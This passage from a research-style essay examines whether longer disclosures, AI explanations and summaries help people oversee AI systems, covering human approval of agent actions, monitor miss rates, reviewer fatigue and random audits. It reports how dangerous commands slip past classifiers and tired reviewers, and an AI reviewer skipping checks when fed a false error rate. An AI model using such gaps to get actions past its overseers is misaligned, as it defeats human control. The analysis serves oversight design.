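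Communication researchers Cynthia Stohl, Michael Stohl and Paul Leonardi pointed out in 2016 that disclosing a large volume of information can hide important facts. This can happen by accident, when nobody can pick them out from the trivial ones, or deliberately, when an organization buries an awkward fact among thousands of harmless ones. Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argued in 2019 that making an algorithm transparent brings no accountability without a critical audience of people able and willing to question it.

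Only the arguments about attention and volume clearly imply that disclosing more can make oversight worse. A disclosure that most people ignore, or that nobody can criticize, achieves nothing, but it also does no harm unless readers misunderstand it and act on the mistake.

Even the argument about attention depends on what the extra pages contain. Suppose a 30,000-word report contains evidence of ten faults, spread evenly. An overseer with one hour reads about 14,300 words and notices half the faults on the pages read, or 2.4 on average. If the developer mixes in another 30,000 words of routine material, the overseer finds only 1.2. But if the new pages contain evidence of ten more faults, the overseer still finds 2.4, although the detection rate halves because there are now 20 to find. A reader who can recognize and skip routine material loses almost nothing in either case.

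### The apartment experiments

The best-known experiments on this question used something much simpler than a system card. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model that added up a few amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

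The researchers randomly assigned people to see these amounts or only the model's estimate. They also varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight. The estimates were the same in nearly every case, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The model badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though the workings could have helped them notice the error.

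| Experiment | People | What was different | Chance that someone who saw the workings corrected the price less than someone who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 55% |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | 60% |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first made their own estimates | 50% |
| 4 | 397 | No warning | 60% |
| 4 | 403 | Warning about the unusual layout | 50% |

The last column is a rough conversion of the published test statistics, and 50% would mean no effect. The harm was real but modest. In the first two experiments, it was less clear for a second apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants who saw the model's workings made worse estimates for that apartment, but the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

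Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. The fourth experiment gives this explanation some support, since a message pointing out the odd layout removed the harm, though a small gap may have remained for an even stranger apartment. In the third experiment, people looked at each apartment and priced it before they saw the model, which probably helped them notice the bathrooms.

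"Overload" may be the wrong word, though, because the simpler model displayed only a couple of amounts, and showing people eight factors instead of two did not make them noticeably worse at correcting the mistake. The eight-factor display did, however, lead to the worst estimates for ordinary apartments. Seeing the model's workings may have distracted people from the layout or made the high price look justified. In either case, pointing out the unusual feature would help more than shortening the display.

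The participants were also laypeople recruited online, and they used one very simple model. The experiments show that transparency can backfire, but we can't infer from them how a specialist would react to hundreds of pages of test results.

### Explanations from newer AI systems

Nobody seems to have repeated the apartment experiments exactly. Recent studies mostly test written explanations, which today's AI systems produce just as fluently for wrong answers as for right ones.

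In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to choose medication for 15 patients each. The students received advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and a random half also saw its reasons. Seeing the reasons raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong.

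Overall, the explanations helped by 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on average with any AI that is right more than 44% of the time. But explanations can weaken oversight even when they improve the average decision, because an overseer's job is to catch the cases in which the AI is wrong, and the explanations did harm in those cases.

Adding probabilities to the advice did not protect students either. When the AI was wrong, students lost 6.6 points from seeing explanations if the advice included percentages and 3.1 points if it didn't. Capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves lost the most, at 12.4 points.

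Practicing doctors may be harder to mislead. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in Nature Medicine in which laypeople and primary care physicians judged images of skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answer alone reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6%, and adding a written explanation increased the drop to 21.1%. The physicians were much better at resisting explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. Explanations didn't make them significantly more accurate than the answer alone, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Khanna and colleagues, since even their most capable students had not yet practiced medicine.

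Showing an AI's reasoning can help people find its errors, but adding a plan to that reasoning can remove the benefit. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people an AI's solutions to short problems in six formats, with errors planted in some of them. People located the error 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning, compared with 60% when they saw little more than an answer. When the AI set out a plan and then followed it, they located the error 57.1% of the time. They also wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions in this format, compared with 7.7% for plain steps. Slightly more people nevertheless preferred the version with a plan.

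These percentages rest on very few judgments (95.5% is probably 21 out of 22), and an answer without reasoning leaves few places to look for an error. Still, the results suggest that asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to choose one.

Other studies have had mixed results. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes work by Melina Kunar and colleagues in which greater transparency about a computer aid made people worse at a visual search. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicting demand for bicycles were about equally accurate whether or not they could see a model's workings. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a wordy display of an AI agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them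 more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations can help when they save the overseer work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. They tested this with mazes in which a simulated AI told participants which of four exits was correct, and it was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

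In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong answers with the route highlighted, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze that size.

Another group received the same route in words ("left, up, right"), which did not help them. The two versions contained the same information, so the difference must have come from the effort of using it. The researchers also tried coloring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. With that version, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

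Unlike most explanations, these contained a visible mistake, such as a line through a wall, whenever the answer was wrong. GPT-4o's reasons for choosing the wrong medicine contained no comparable mistake that a student could easily see. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. An explanation helps an overseer if it looks wrong when the answer is wrong, and if the overseer can see that faster than they could work out the answer alone.

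### The case for publishing more

A public document can be useful even if the average reader misses almost everything in it, because one good reader may be enough. Only one of the 33 uninstructed code reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues spotted the logged password. If all 33 had been reviewing the same real product, that one person could have had the flaw fixed.

Having more overseers also helps. One overseer who finds 8% of the faults in the Fable 5 card in an hour provides little protection alone. But if 50 people each have an independent 8% chance of noticing a particular fault, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them will. In practice their chances aren't independent, because readers share blind spots. If all 50 read only the executive summary, they will find little more than one of them would.

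A full record also helps people who come back to it with more time or a better question. In the apartment experiments, the model's figures misled participants who had to name a price on the spot, but the same figures helped researchers find the model's weaknesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments that it would misprice. They say this analysis would have been harder with a model whose workings they couldn't see.

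Publication may also improve a developer's conduct, because a developer that knows outsiders will read its test results has a reason to fix whatever would look bad. Anthropic, for example, quickly reversed its policy of secretly hampering work on rival models after disclosing it. But that disclosure had angered many readers, so the reversal isn't evidence that developers respond to duller disclosures.

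Finally, a shorter document can leave out the damaging fact, and readers are bad at noticing what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgment of a pictured situation, along with its reasoning, which the researchers had often damaged on purpose. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% of people said it contained an error, and 66% did when it included an invented detail, but only 39% did when an important step was missing. Even when the reasoning was undamaged, 15.5% reported an error. If readers of safety reports behave similarly, a developer can hide a fact more easily by leaving it out than by contradicting it.

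### Long reports with basic facts missing

AI developers can publish hundreds of pages and still leave out basic information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results from tests of AI models and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, test and scoring method. For 96.5% of the combinations, the record lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test.

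Records most often omitted the limit on the length of the model's answers (95.6%) and the temperature (93.9%), which controls how random those answers are. Every record of an AI agent test omitted both the plan for running the test and the limits placed on the agent.

The 96.5% figure may make the problem look worse than it is. Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards and databases as well as contributed records, so they may have counted a setting as missing when a developer mentioned it only in the text of a system card. A missing temperature is also much less serious than a missing safety test. But developers did worse than outsiders on the same measure. Across 180 pairs of a model and a test for which both had reported results, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

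Missing settings would matter less if several organizations ran each test and got the same answer. But for 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one organization had reported results. In 94 of the 181 cases where different organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

Disclosing more doesn't have to give overseers more to read. Supplying the two most commonly missing settings would barely lengthen a report. For 500 test results, it would add 1,000 numbers, which anyone repeating a test would need but few overseers would have to read.

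Shen and colleagues make a similar point about AI training data. The first of three gaps they identify in disclosure policy is between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. A novelist would learn little from this summary about whether a company used a particular book. A tool for checking whether any given text is in the data would reveal more and take seconds to use.

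The second gap is between what developers must disclose and what anyone can verify. Nobody can tell whether people consented to the use of their data by questioning a model. The third is between disclosing a practice and changing it, since a developer can comply fully and carry on as before. Shen and colleagues write about data, but the same problems could easily arise with safety tests.

Governments also need people who can use the information disclosed to them. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if agencies have the technical expertise and capacity to identify and verify the relevant information. They judged that no US agency was well placed or resourced to audit AI systems. Their essay dates from around 2023, so it is weak evidence about agencies today. It does show that a government can lack the audience Kemper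 and Kolkman describe, though more staff could supply one.

Disclosure sometimes begins before there is an audience able to use it. Graham's *Disclosure Dilemmas* describes how this happened in American finance. The laws of 1933 and 1934 that required companies to report to investors did not initially set a standard format, and they left out railroads and banks. Over the following decades, accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on the reports, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. If AI disclosures have too few competent readers today, they may gain more in the same way, but AI developers replace their models within months, while the audience for financial reports developed over decades.

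### When each side is right

In the apartment and medical experiments, researchers put extra material in front of people who were about to make a decision. They did not test the effect of making the material available elsewhere for anyone who wants it, which is mostly what the case for publication is about. The results are therefore a better guide to what belongs on an approval screen than to what a developer should publish.

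Disclosing more is most likely to make oversight worse when an overseer has little time, must decide alone, and can't tell which details matter. A user facing an AI agent's permission prompt is often in this position. A fluent paragraph on why the agent wants to delete a folder could make the user less careful, even though the agent could write an equally fluent one for a bad reason. A list of the files it would delete is more useful, if the list is short enough to read and the user would recognize a file that shouldn't be on it.

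Defenders of disclosure are most likely to be right when readers can choose what to look at, some of them know what a fault looks like, and someone can still act on what they find. System cards meet these conditions fairly well for outside researchers, who can spend weeks on a single chapter, but badly for an official who must decide within a few days whether a release is safe.

Deliberately burying information in a long document is a problem even for patient readers, but shortening the document does not reliably fix it. If Anthropic had shortened the Fable 5 card by leaving out its policy on rival models, readers would not have known there was a policy to object to. Mentioning the policy in the executive summary would have made it easier to find.

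## How should a fixed amount of review time be divided?

An official with a few days to judge a system card, or a programmer with an hour to review ten pull requests, can't study everything. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes supervising many AI agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. Someone has to decide which agents to scrutinize and when an agent should stop and ask.

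A simple model shows how much these choices matter. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for readers of system cards.

### How the chance of finding a fault grows with time

Suppose a page contains one fault. In the model, the chance that a reviewer has found it after t minutes is

p(t) = m(1 − e^(−t/k))

Here m is the best chance the reviewer can reach, however long they look, and k measures how slow they are. After k minutes a reviewer has reached 63% of m, after 2k minutes 86%, and after 3k minutes 95%. Each extra minute adds less than the one before. Expertise lowers k and may also raise m.

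The exponential shape comes from the theory of hunting submarines, which Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy during the Second World War and later published in part in *The Theory of Search* (1957). Morse (1974) explains the reasoning in *Search Theory*. A person scanning an area takes two to four glimpses a second in roughly random directions, and each has a small chance g of landing on the target. The chance that n glimpses all miss is (1 − g)^n, which is very close to e^(−gn).

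Morse reports that the formula also fits people looking for a particular book on disordered shelves, who cover 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, checking each of 1,000 books once, in order, would take just under seven minutes. A random search of the same length finds the book only 63% of the time, because the searcher looks at some books twice and others not at all.

The limit m is added to Koopman's formula because a reviewer can look straight at a fault without recognizing it, as some participants did in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

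It is less certain that the curve describes careful reading. De Guenin warned in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) that the exponential form was fairly realistic for many military searches but had "definite drawbacks" elsewhere. Under the model, the code reviewers who did no better with more time had reached the flat part of the curve, and m was not far above the 48% of planted bugs they caught. Patent examiners seem to be on the steep part, because they grant more applications when they have fewer hours.

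A small experiment on an AI reviewer gives the curve some support. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model check short financial briefs, each with nine figures, by looking up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup was much more useful than any later one, but the later ones were about equally useful, so the exponential curve fits only a little better than a straight line.

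### Twenty pages or two hundred

A reviewer with m = 0.9 and k = 3 might have 60 minutes to find one fault in a document. That allows three minutes per page if the document has 20 pages, but only 18 seconds per page if it has 200.

| Reviewer and plan | Minutes per page | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewer, 20-page document | 3 | 57% |
| Ordinary reviewer, all of a 200-page document | 0.3 | 9% |
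| Ordinary reviewer, 20 of the 200 pages, chosen by a guide | 3 | 46% |
| Expert, all 200 pages | 0.3 | 25% |
| Expert, the same 20 pages | 3 | 72% |

The guide in the table, which could be an index, a colleague or a program, points to the right 20 pages four times in five. The expert has m = 0.95 and k = 1, and so works three times as fast as the ordinary reviewer.

With these numbers, knowing where to look helps more than expertise. Without the guide, the ordinary reviewer would need about seven hours to reach the same 46%. The guide has to be right only 15% of the time to beat skimming the whole document, and 43% of the time to match the expert who reads everything. Choosing 20 pages at random would be worse than skimming, because they would contain the fault only one time in ten, and the reviewer would find it in about 6% of cases.

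If the guide picks the wrong pages, neither the ordinary reviewer nor the expert will find the fault, however carefully they read.

### Spending each minute where it is worth most

Real items differ in how likely they are to contain a fault and in how much harm it would do. Let w be the product of the two, the expected harm if nobody reviews the item. Spending t minutes on it averts w × p(t) of that harm on average, and the next minute is worth about

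w × (m/k) × e^(−t/k)

If the next minute is worth more on one item than on another, the reviewer gains by moving time to the first. Moving it lowers the value of further minutes there and raises it on the item that lost time. The best division is reached when the next minute is worth the same on every item that gets any time, and no more than that on the items that get none. Solving for t, an item that gets time should have

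t = T/n + k(ln w − average of ln w)

where T is the total time, n is the number of items that get time, and the average is over those items. Each doubling of an item's expected harm adds the same number of minutes, about 0.69k, rather than doubling the time it gets.

The table applies this rule to a programmer who has an hour for four pull requests, with m = 0.9 and k = 15. Harm is measured as the hours of work needed to repair the damage if a fault gets through.

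| Pull request | Chance of a serious fault | Harm | Expected harm | Best time | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login system | 10% | 100 hours | 10 hours | 31.5 minutes | 79% |
| Payments | 20% | 25 hours | 5 hours | 21.1 minutes | 68% |
| Search page | 20% | 10 hours | 2 hours | 7.4 minutes | 35% |
| Help page | 10% | 5 hours | 0.5 hours | none | 0% |

This division averts 12.0 hours of expected harm. Giving each change 15 minutes would avert 10.0 hours, and spending the whole hour on the login system would avert only 8.8. So a reviewer who knows which change is riskiest can still spend too much time on it.

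The help page gets no time because even its first minute would be worth less than another minute on any of the other changes. It gets some only once the reviewer has about 100 minutes in total. An expert with k = 5 should give it nearly seven minutes of the hour, because the expert gets through the more dangerous changes faster.

Search theorists have long known that the best search plan can leave some places out entirely. In an example from Morse, a target is in one of four places, with chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A searcher with only a small amount of effort available should divide it roughly 60 to 40 between the first two places and ignore the others, even though there is a 30% chance that the target is in one of them.

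For a reader with a guide, each recommended page is 36 times as likely to contain the fault as each of the other 180 pages. By the same rule, the reader should spend almost 11 minutes on every recommended page, more than three and a half hours in all, before opening any other.

Reviewers don't need to know in advance how long they will have. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes Koopman's result for a search of two regions. If the search fails and more effort becomes available, dividing the extra effort optimally gives each region the same total as planning for all the effort from the start. An overseer who may be interrupted can keep choosing whichever item would benefit most from the next minute of review.

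### How much checking a given risk needs

Auditors start from the risk they are willing to accept and work back to the amount of checking. *Audit risk* is the chance of approving accounts that are materially wrong. The usual formula is

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the US standard on audit risk, defines three component risks. Inherent risk is the risk of an important error before any checks. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor also misses it. The standard says only that audit risk is "a function of" these risks, but auditors conventionally multiply the first two, as TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* confirms.

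Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% audit risk, inherent risk is 50%, and the company's controls miss 40% of errors. Then 20% of such accounts reach the auditor with an error. Detection risk can be at most 25%, so the auditor has to catch at least 75% of those errors. If the controls miss 80%, the auditor has to catch at least 87.5%.

For the ordinary reviewer in the model, raising the share of faults caught from 75% to 87.5% doubles the time per page, from 5.4 minutes to 10.8. If inherent risk times control risk is above 50%, no amount of time is enough, because this reviewer misses at least 10% of faults however long they look. The remaining options are better controls, a more expert reviewer, or not approving the item.

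With AI agents, inherent risk could be the chance that an agent attempts something dangerous, control risk the share of such actions that an automatic monitor misses, and detection risk the share of those missed actions that a human then approves. Detection risk has to be measured on the actions that the monitor misses, not on all dangerous actions. In Anthropic's permission experiment, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands overall. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 9.5% of the dangerous commands would get past both. The true figure was 10.4%, because testers approved a larger share of the commands that the classifier had missed.

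A reviewer can also weigh the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. In an example by Lijo, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it, and ten hours to fix if it gets through. Checking then saves time only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The best checking time is 12.3 minutes per draft at an error rate of 10%, and less than one minute at 1%.

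In both cases, errors get through in 0.85% of drafts. A more accurate AI saves the reviewer time without making the finished work more accurate, until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. This result assumes that the curve is exponential, that the reviewer would eventually find every error, and that the reviewer knows the true error rate.

### When too many reviews wear out the reviewer

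So far the model has given the reviewer's sixtieth minute the same value as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines what happens if later minutes are worth less. Turan, an independent researcher, simulated a program that scores each of a coding agent's actions for risk, lets low-scoring actions run, and escalates the rest to a person.

The simulated person catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds some capacity. After that, their chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it levels off at 20%. Turan ran 125 hand-labeled actions through this system and varied the score at which it escalated them.

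| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the person lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending about two-thirds lets 42% through. Sending too few also lets harmful actions through, because the program approves them itself.

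Turan says this is a simulation with assumed fatigue, so the best rate is below 100% because of the assumptions, and this is not a finding about people. Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but even early on they refused only about 17%, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything when fresh. The actions were also unusually risky, since Turan labeled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, while most commands in an ordinary session are harmless.

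Escalating fewer actions helps this reviewer because the scoring program removes mostly safe ones, so the reviewer reaches more of the dangerous actions before tiring. If the scores were no better than chance, escalating everything would be the best policy, because even an exhausted reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five.

Changing the order of review could have the same effect. Under Turan's fatigue formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about 37% of the 83 dangerous actions if those all came first, whether or not the reviewer went on to the 42 safe ones. This assumes that the scores perfectly separate dangerous actions from safe ones. Reordering also suits a queue of finished work better than live permission prompts, which a user has to answer as they come.

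It is also unclear which actions count as risky. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 45 of them safe in the "cautious" role and 87 in the "pragmatic" role. Human reviewers might agree with each other more or less than these roles did. But anyone who sets an escalation rate is also choosing how much risk to tolerate, and a single safety score doesn't show that choice.

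### What happens when the risk estimates are wrong

All these rules depend on someone's estimate of where the faults are. The best search plan maximizes the searcher's estimate of the chance of success, and *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) examines how this estimate can differ from the true chance. If the programmer in the earlier example is wrong about the help page, the plan won't correct the mistake, because nobody will read the page.

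Lijo tested how a wrong estimate of the error rate affects an AI reviewer. The reviewer checked 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained an error. It was told that a lookup takes three minutes and a missed error loses ten hours. When given the true error rate, it let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of each brief's nine figures on average and checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs. Nine briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure.

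Skipping the full check was a sensible response to the false information the reviewer had been given. According to its instructions, checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing ten hours is an expected loss of only 18 minutes. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

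The experiment tested one AI model with explicitly stated costs, so it is not direct evidence about people. Lijo cites separate evidence that people have a similar weakness, a 2005 paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner on how often people miss rare items in visual searches. An overseer who reads in a summary that serious problems are very rare may therefore be less likely to find the ones that exist.

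Overestimating the risk of errors wastes less time than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, when finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, including time spent on later repairs, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about seven.

### Random checks on what nobody would read

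Estimates can also become inaccurate because authors respond to them. If programmers learn that nobody reviews changes to the help page, they have less reason to be careful there, and anyone with something to hide has a reason to put it there. The same applies to a developer who knows which chapters of a safety report officials skip.

Morse analyzes a similar problem, in which guards patrol a border and infiltrators choose where to cross. Any fixed patrol leaves a gap, so the guards should choose their position at random and spend the most time where they are least likely to spot anyone. Suppose a patrol catches 80% of the infiltrators who cross near it on open ground but only 40% in forest. If it spends a third of its time on open ground and two-thirds in the forest, it catches 27% of infiltrators wherever they cross. If it divides its time equally, they will all cross in the forest and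 it will catch 20%. For an overseer, the technical appendix corresponds to the forest because faults are hardest to see there.

Morse's example assumes that every crossing does equal harm and that infiltrators know the guards' habits. Morse also thought this branch of the theory was not yet ready for practical use. Regardless of these details, every item should have some chance of review if authors can work out which items would otherwise never be reviewed.

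Spending a little time on low-risk items only slightly reduces the expected harm averted. If the programmer with four pull requests spent six minutes of the hour on the help page, the expected harm averted would fall from 12.0 hours to 11.7. With hundreds of low-risk items, it is better to pick one or two at random and read them properly, because six minutes spread over all of them would achieve almost nothing.

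Random checks also show whether the risk estimates are right, which checks on suspicious items cannot do. Auditors already rely on sampling, which PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as testing only some of the items in a group to judge some characteristic of the whole group.

A useful estimate takes many checks, however. By a standard formula that Lijo applies to AI drafts, if 60 randomly chosen items contain no errors, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the items contain one. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors in the items they read, finding none in 60 items rules out only error rates above about 10%. At 15 minutes an item, 60 checks take 15 hours, so a reviewer who sets aside six minutes of each review hour for them would need 150 hours of review to finish.

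## Do summaries and layered documents help readers decide?

Most readers of a long document use its summary to decide which pages to read, and many read only the summary. Layered disclosure presents the same information at several levels of detail and is meant to serve both readers who stop after one page and those who want to check the figures.

### From privacy notices to system cards

The idea of layering documents comes from privacy notices, in which companies explain what they do with personal data. In 2004 the EU's data protection authorities jointly recommended notices with up to three layers. A short notice would tell people who was collecting their data, why, and where to read more. A condensed notice would add points such as who else might receive the data, and a full notice would contain everything the law required. The layers had to satisfy the law only as a whole, so a company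 could leave a legally required fact out of the layer most people would see.

An early test of layered notices was discouraging. In 2009 Aleecia McDonald and colleagues asked 749 internet users questions about companies' privacy practices. People with layered notices answered faster than people with ordinary ones, but less accurately. They may have stopped at the short layer even when the answer was further down.

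### A one-page card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports the best direct test of a summary of an AI system. Its one-page card covers the system's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards, the data and models it uses, and where to complain. A QR code links to the full report.

The 235 participants all lived in the United States. They were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who resembled the US population in age, sex and race. Each wrote two emails of 50 to 250 words, one using a card and the other using a full report. The emails were about two imaginary systems, a supermarket checkout that recognizes customers' faces and a parking-lot camera that reads license plates. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the system's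 operator, either to say thank you or to ask for the system to be removed.

| Group | Quality with report (out of 5) | Quality with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The times include reading and writing. Two researchers scored every email without knowing which format its writer had used. They agreed on 85% of the ratings and settled the others with the rest of the team. To get a 5, an email needed a clear recommendation, details specific to the system, and varied arguments about topics such as risks, safeguards, data and benefits.

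Those are almost the same as the card's headings, so someone who copied a line from each part of the card would have scored well. This may be why members of the public with a card outscored compliance experts with a report, and why people's self-rated expertise made no detectable difference. But compliance experts scored 1.3 points higher with the card while making only 0.3 more arguments per email, so their emails must have improved in other ways too.

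The scores also don't show whether anyone made a better decision. A person who welcomed the face-recognizing checkout and a person who opposed it could both get a 5. Bogucka and colleagues gave the report the same content as the card at greater length, so the card left out nothing that would have changed a reader's mind. An overseer needs to know whether people catch a serious flaw that appears only in the detail. Researchers could test this by planting such a flaw in the full report but not on the card, then counting how many people in each group object to it.

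The "full report" was also much easier to read than a system card. Every group took less than ten minutes on average to read it and write the email. At 238 words a minute, a person can read about 2,400 words in ten minutes, even with no time spent writing, so the report was short or people skimmed it. The card saved them between one and two and a half minutes.

Most people in each group preferred the card (58% of developers, 58% of compliance experts and 70% of the public). But one developer found it a little simple and wrote, "I can't help but think there may be something missing." Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards can replace detailed reports when someone has to prove compliance.

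### A short prospectus that saved time

About two-thirds of mutual fund investors were buying funds without reading the full prospectus when the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a shorter one. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011) tested the proposal in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* They asked Harvard staff to choose one portfolio of stock funds and one of bond funds, and randomly gave them either full or short prospectuses.

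According to the FINRA Foundation's account of the experiment, the short version cut the average time people spent from 31.2 minutes to 22.5. It did not significantly reduce the fees they paid or make them more confident, and the experiment found no evidence that it changed their choices.

With either document, many participants failed to avoid sales loads, even when they were investing for only one month. A sales load is a one-off fee that an investor might recover over many years but almost certainly won't recover in a month. Beshears and colleagues calculated that these choices made sense only if participants expected their portfolios to beat the cheapest ones by 24 percentage points a year. It is much more likely that they overlooked the fees or didn't understand them.

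Reaching the same decision in 28% less time is useful, especially for an overseer with a queue. But Beshears and colleagues found no improvement in the decisions themselves. That should lower expectations of the AI card, which Bogucka's team tested by measuring how well people argued for a decision. Shortening a text doesn't help readers who see the crucial number but don't know what it means.

### Notes that auditors highlight

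A summary can also change how people read the rest of a document. Auditors in many countries now have to describe *key audit matters*, the issues that needed the most attention, such as the value of an asset that is hard to price. Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018), in *The Informational Value of Key Audit Matters in the Auditor's Report*, used eye tracking to see how these descriptions affect readers. Participants received an auditor's report with zero, one or three key audit matters.

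People who read about a key audit matter turned to the related parts of the accounts sooner and paid them more attention. When the auditor highlighted three matters, people paid less attention to everything else. In another experiment, *When Do Investors Value Key Audit Matters?* (2021) found that paragraphs about key audit matters also drew investors' attention away from the core messages of the auditor's report.

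This isn't necessarily bad. In the model of divided review time, a guide to 20 pages out of 200 had to be right only 15% of the time to beat skimming, and an auditor who has spent weeks on the accounts should do better than that. However, the auditor who chooses what to highlight is independent of the company, whereas the developer of an AI model usually writes both the system card and its summary.

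### What Evaluation Cards and STREAM put first

Two recent projects would give developers less freedom to choose what readers see first. One is Evaluation Cards, a website that Reuel and colleagues described in June 2026. It shows a plain-language summary of each AI test record by default, and visitors can switch to a research mode for the technical details.

A test's summary begins with three notes on what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. If the settings behind a score are missing, the summary includes the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented," and the research mode lists the missing settings. Readers can also trace a score to its source. For example, they can trace the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH to a score that the firm Artificial Analysis reported for MATH-500, a particular version of the test.

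Because software produces both modes from one record, the summary shouldn't contradict the detail. A wrong number in the record will still appear in both, so the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the site, lets readers flag errors and tracks corrections. The larger problem is that the median test has only 10.7% of the documentation the site looks for, which leaves little to summarize.

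The evidence that Evaluation Cards help readers comes from interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. All the policy specialists said that people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical detail. One called the time the site saves "huge". Reuel and colleagues plan a systematic study of usability, but they have not yet measured the time saved or the quality of readers' decisions.

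The other project, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the first criteria, developers should explain which danger a test is relevant to, state what score would confirm or rule out that danger, and show a sample question.

STREAM comes with a three-page template. Its results section begins with the developer's conclusion, followed by a table of the evidence and how much each item contributed. The developer then states how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed. Both answers would be valuable to outsiders, who otherwise know very little about how much time a developer's own overseers have.

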